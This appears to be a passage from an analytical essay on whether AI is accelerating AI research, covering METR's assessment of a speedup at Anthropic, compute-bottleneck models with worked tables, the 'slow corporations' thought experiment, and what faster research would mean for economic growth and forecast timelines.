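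Even an acceleration in pretraining might not come from better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Agents can help select and clean data, but that differs from inventing an algorithm. The balance could also be different in leading developers' much larger training runs.

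### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR had access to internal information and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

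Cotra explains that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each contributes half and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they contribute two-thirds. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so a threefold speedup takes nine times the labor. Allowing for diminishing returns, Cotra arrives at about ten times, close to the informal estimate of 12 times by Anthropic's staff.

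Self-reports are weak evidence because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) cites earlier self-reported gains of about four times from Anthropic and about two times from its own study, and says both sources urge great caution. Output measures can also mislead. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, infers only that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive.

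Anthropic's researchers may also have had more computing to work with. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, a threefold speedup takes 7.4 times the labor if computing is unchanged, but only 4.2 times if the company doubles its research computing. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

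Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up to OpenAI. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that change. Anthropic's progress sped up in a similar way about a year later, so it may have had the same cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

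METR may have had good answers to these objections, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. So although there is good evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster, outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgment about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the report's findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterward. More capable models produced more research labor than he had expected, but the findings give much less evidence on whether additional labor keeps helping when computing for experiments is limited.

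### Can research speed up without more computing?

Skeptics of a software explosion argue that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and once they are using their computing as well as they can, adding more researchers helps little. As ideas get harder to find, each one also takes more experiments, so progress on fixed hardware should slow down.

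Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With labor *L* and computing *C* both set to 1 today and given equal weight, the speed of progress is

*Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

When *ρ* is 0, the formula becomes √(*L·C*) and more labor always speeds up progress. When *ρ* is negative, progress without more computing can never exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*) times today's speed, however much labor there is. The table shows the speed with computing fixed.

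| *ρ* | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, even unlimited AI labor would speed it up by a factor of less than six. But at the tenfold increase that Cotra infers for Anthropic, the first three rows differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so Anthropic's experience so far can't show which row is right.

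*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues for a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. Manufacturing estimates of *ρ* typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. When eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if all their colleagues became as good as the best one, their median answer was that progress would be six times faster. AI researchers can also often learn something from a smaller experiment, whereas a factory can't save capital by replacing its machines with miniature ones.

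The post treats *ρ* = −0.2 and *ρ* = 0 as similar until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since the table already shows a threefold difference at 1,000 times the labor. Overall, the post cautiously estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective computing could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

A more important reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. In the growth model, if progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45 and better software makes only labor more productive, progress accelerates only when *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If better software also allows proportionally more experiments on the same chips, the threshold returns to 1. An *r* of 1.5 would therefore accelerate progress only in the second case.

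Skeptics respond that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. For example, researchers could hardly have learned to train models to use tools by experimenting on models too weak to use them. Fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of large experiments. The post answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has already shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of computing, but this did not slow algorithmic progress.

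### The slow corporations argument

A thought experiment about the opposite case, in which AI companies have much less labor, also bears on the dispute. It compares three companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading developer | Similar to a leading developer today | Among the world's 100 best |
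| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total labor, person-years | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Total computing, H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Most people expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, although both have the same amount of computing. Increasing labor from 15 to 4,000 person-years therefore matters a great deal. Unless today's companies happen to be at the exact point where more labor stops helping, the automated company should achieve far more than the normal one. Its AI would do 50 years of work in one calendar year, so progress would look much faster.

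One reply is that today's companies may well be near such a point, because they choose how to divide their money between salaries and chips. If a company gains equally from the last dollar spent on each, its mix is balanced, and adding only labor would unbalance it. Supporters answer that computing used in AI research grew by about seven orders of magnitude in 12 years, far more than labor did, and neither became useless.

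Another reply is that the comparison is unfair to the slow company. Ordinary training runs take longer than a week, so the slow company couldn't finish even one by current methods. A company that had always worked under such limits would have automated its experiments and learned to run them in parallel, and would lag less. The gap between the slow and normal companies therefore exaggerates the value of labor.

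The objection about large experiments applies here too, since 200,000 brilliant researchers can't run more full-size experiments than their chips allow. But they could build smaller models. Training with a thousandth as much computing would set them back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the recent pace, which is reasonable if their research is many times faster. The thought experiment is a good argument against the view that labor hardly matters, but it doesn't show whether the automated company would be 5 or 50 times as fast.

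### From faster research to economic growth

Even if AI automates research completely, the effect on economic growth is uncertain. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that automation can lead to anything from modest to explosive growth, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find and which tasks still need people.

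The parameter *r* gives a simplified version of their result, with *r* now describing technology in the whole economy. Suppose people still produce the goods, but machines do all the research, and society spends a fixed share of its output on those machines. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Compared with an economy in which people do the research, long-run growth in output per person is then multiplied by

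1/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an *r* of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, so automating all research would raise growth by only about half. With an *r* of 0.9, growth would be ten times as fast, and with an *r* of 1 or more it would keep accelerating.

A high *r* for AI software therefore doesn't guarantee rapid growth elsewhere. AI research could accelerate for a year or two while medicines still need trials and power plants still take years to build. The formula also leaves out two effects that would raise growth. Machines could start producing the goods too, and AI might become good at research that people can't do.

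### What each crossover does to a timeline

If design makes up 10% of the cost of a bridge and becomes 80% cheaper, the bridge becomes 8% cheaper. The saving happens once and doesn't make the next crossover happen sooner. The same is true of an evolved antenna, though its better performance may also be worth something to the mission.

A crossover in chip or AI design changes the trend that forecasters use to date other advances. Suppose some AI capability needs 1,000 times today's effective computing, which has been growing 10.7-fold a year. Gains in chip performance per dollar contribute a factor of 1.49 to that growth, and more efficient algorithms contribute a factor of about 3. The table shows how long the wait would be if automated design doubled the speed of progress in one of these areas, which would square its yearly factor.

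| Crossover | Wait for 1,000 times the effective computing |
|---|---|
| Bridges or antennas | 2.9 years |
| Chips, with better ones arriving after two years | 2.8 years |
| Chips, with better ones arriving at once | 2.5 years |
| AI algorithms | 2.0 years |

Because of the manufacturing delay, a crossover in chip design would make little difference to a forecast for the next three years, but it would matter much more over ten years. A crossover in AI algorithms would bring the date forward by almost a year even without a growing feedback loop, and by more if *r* is high enough for progress to keep accelerating.

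Since token bills are already small, other engineering fields would gain mainly from agents that make fewer mistakes or write faster simulators.
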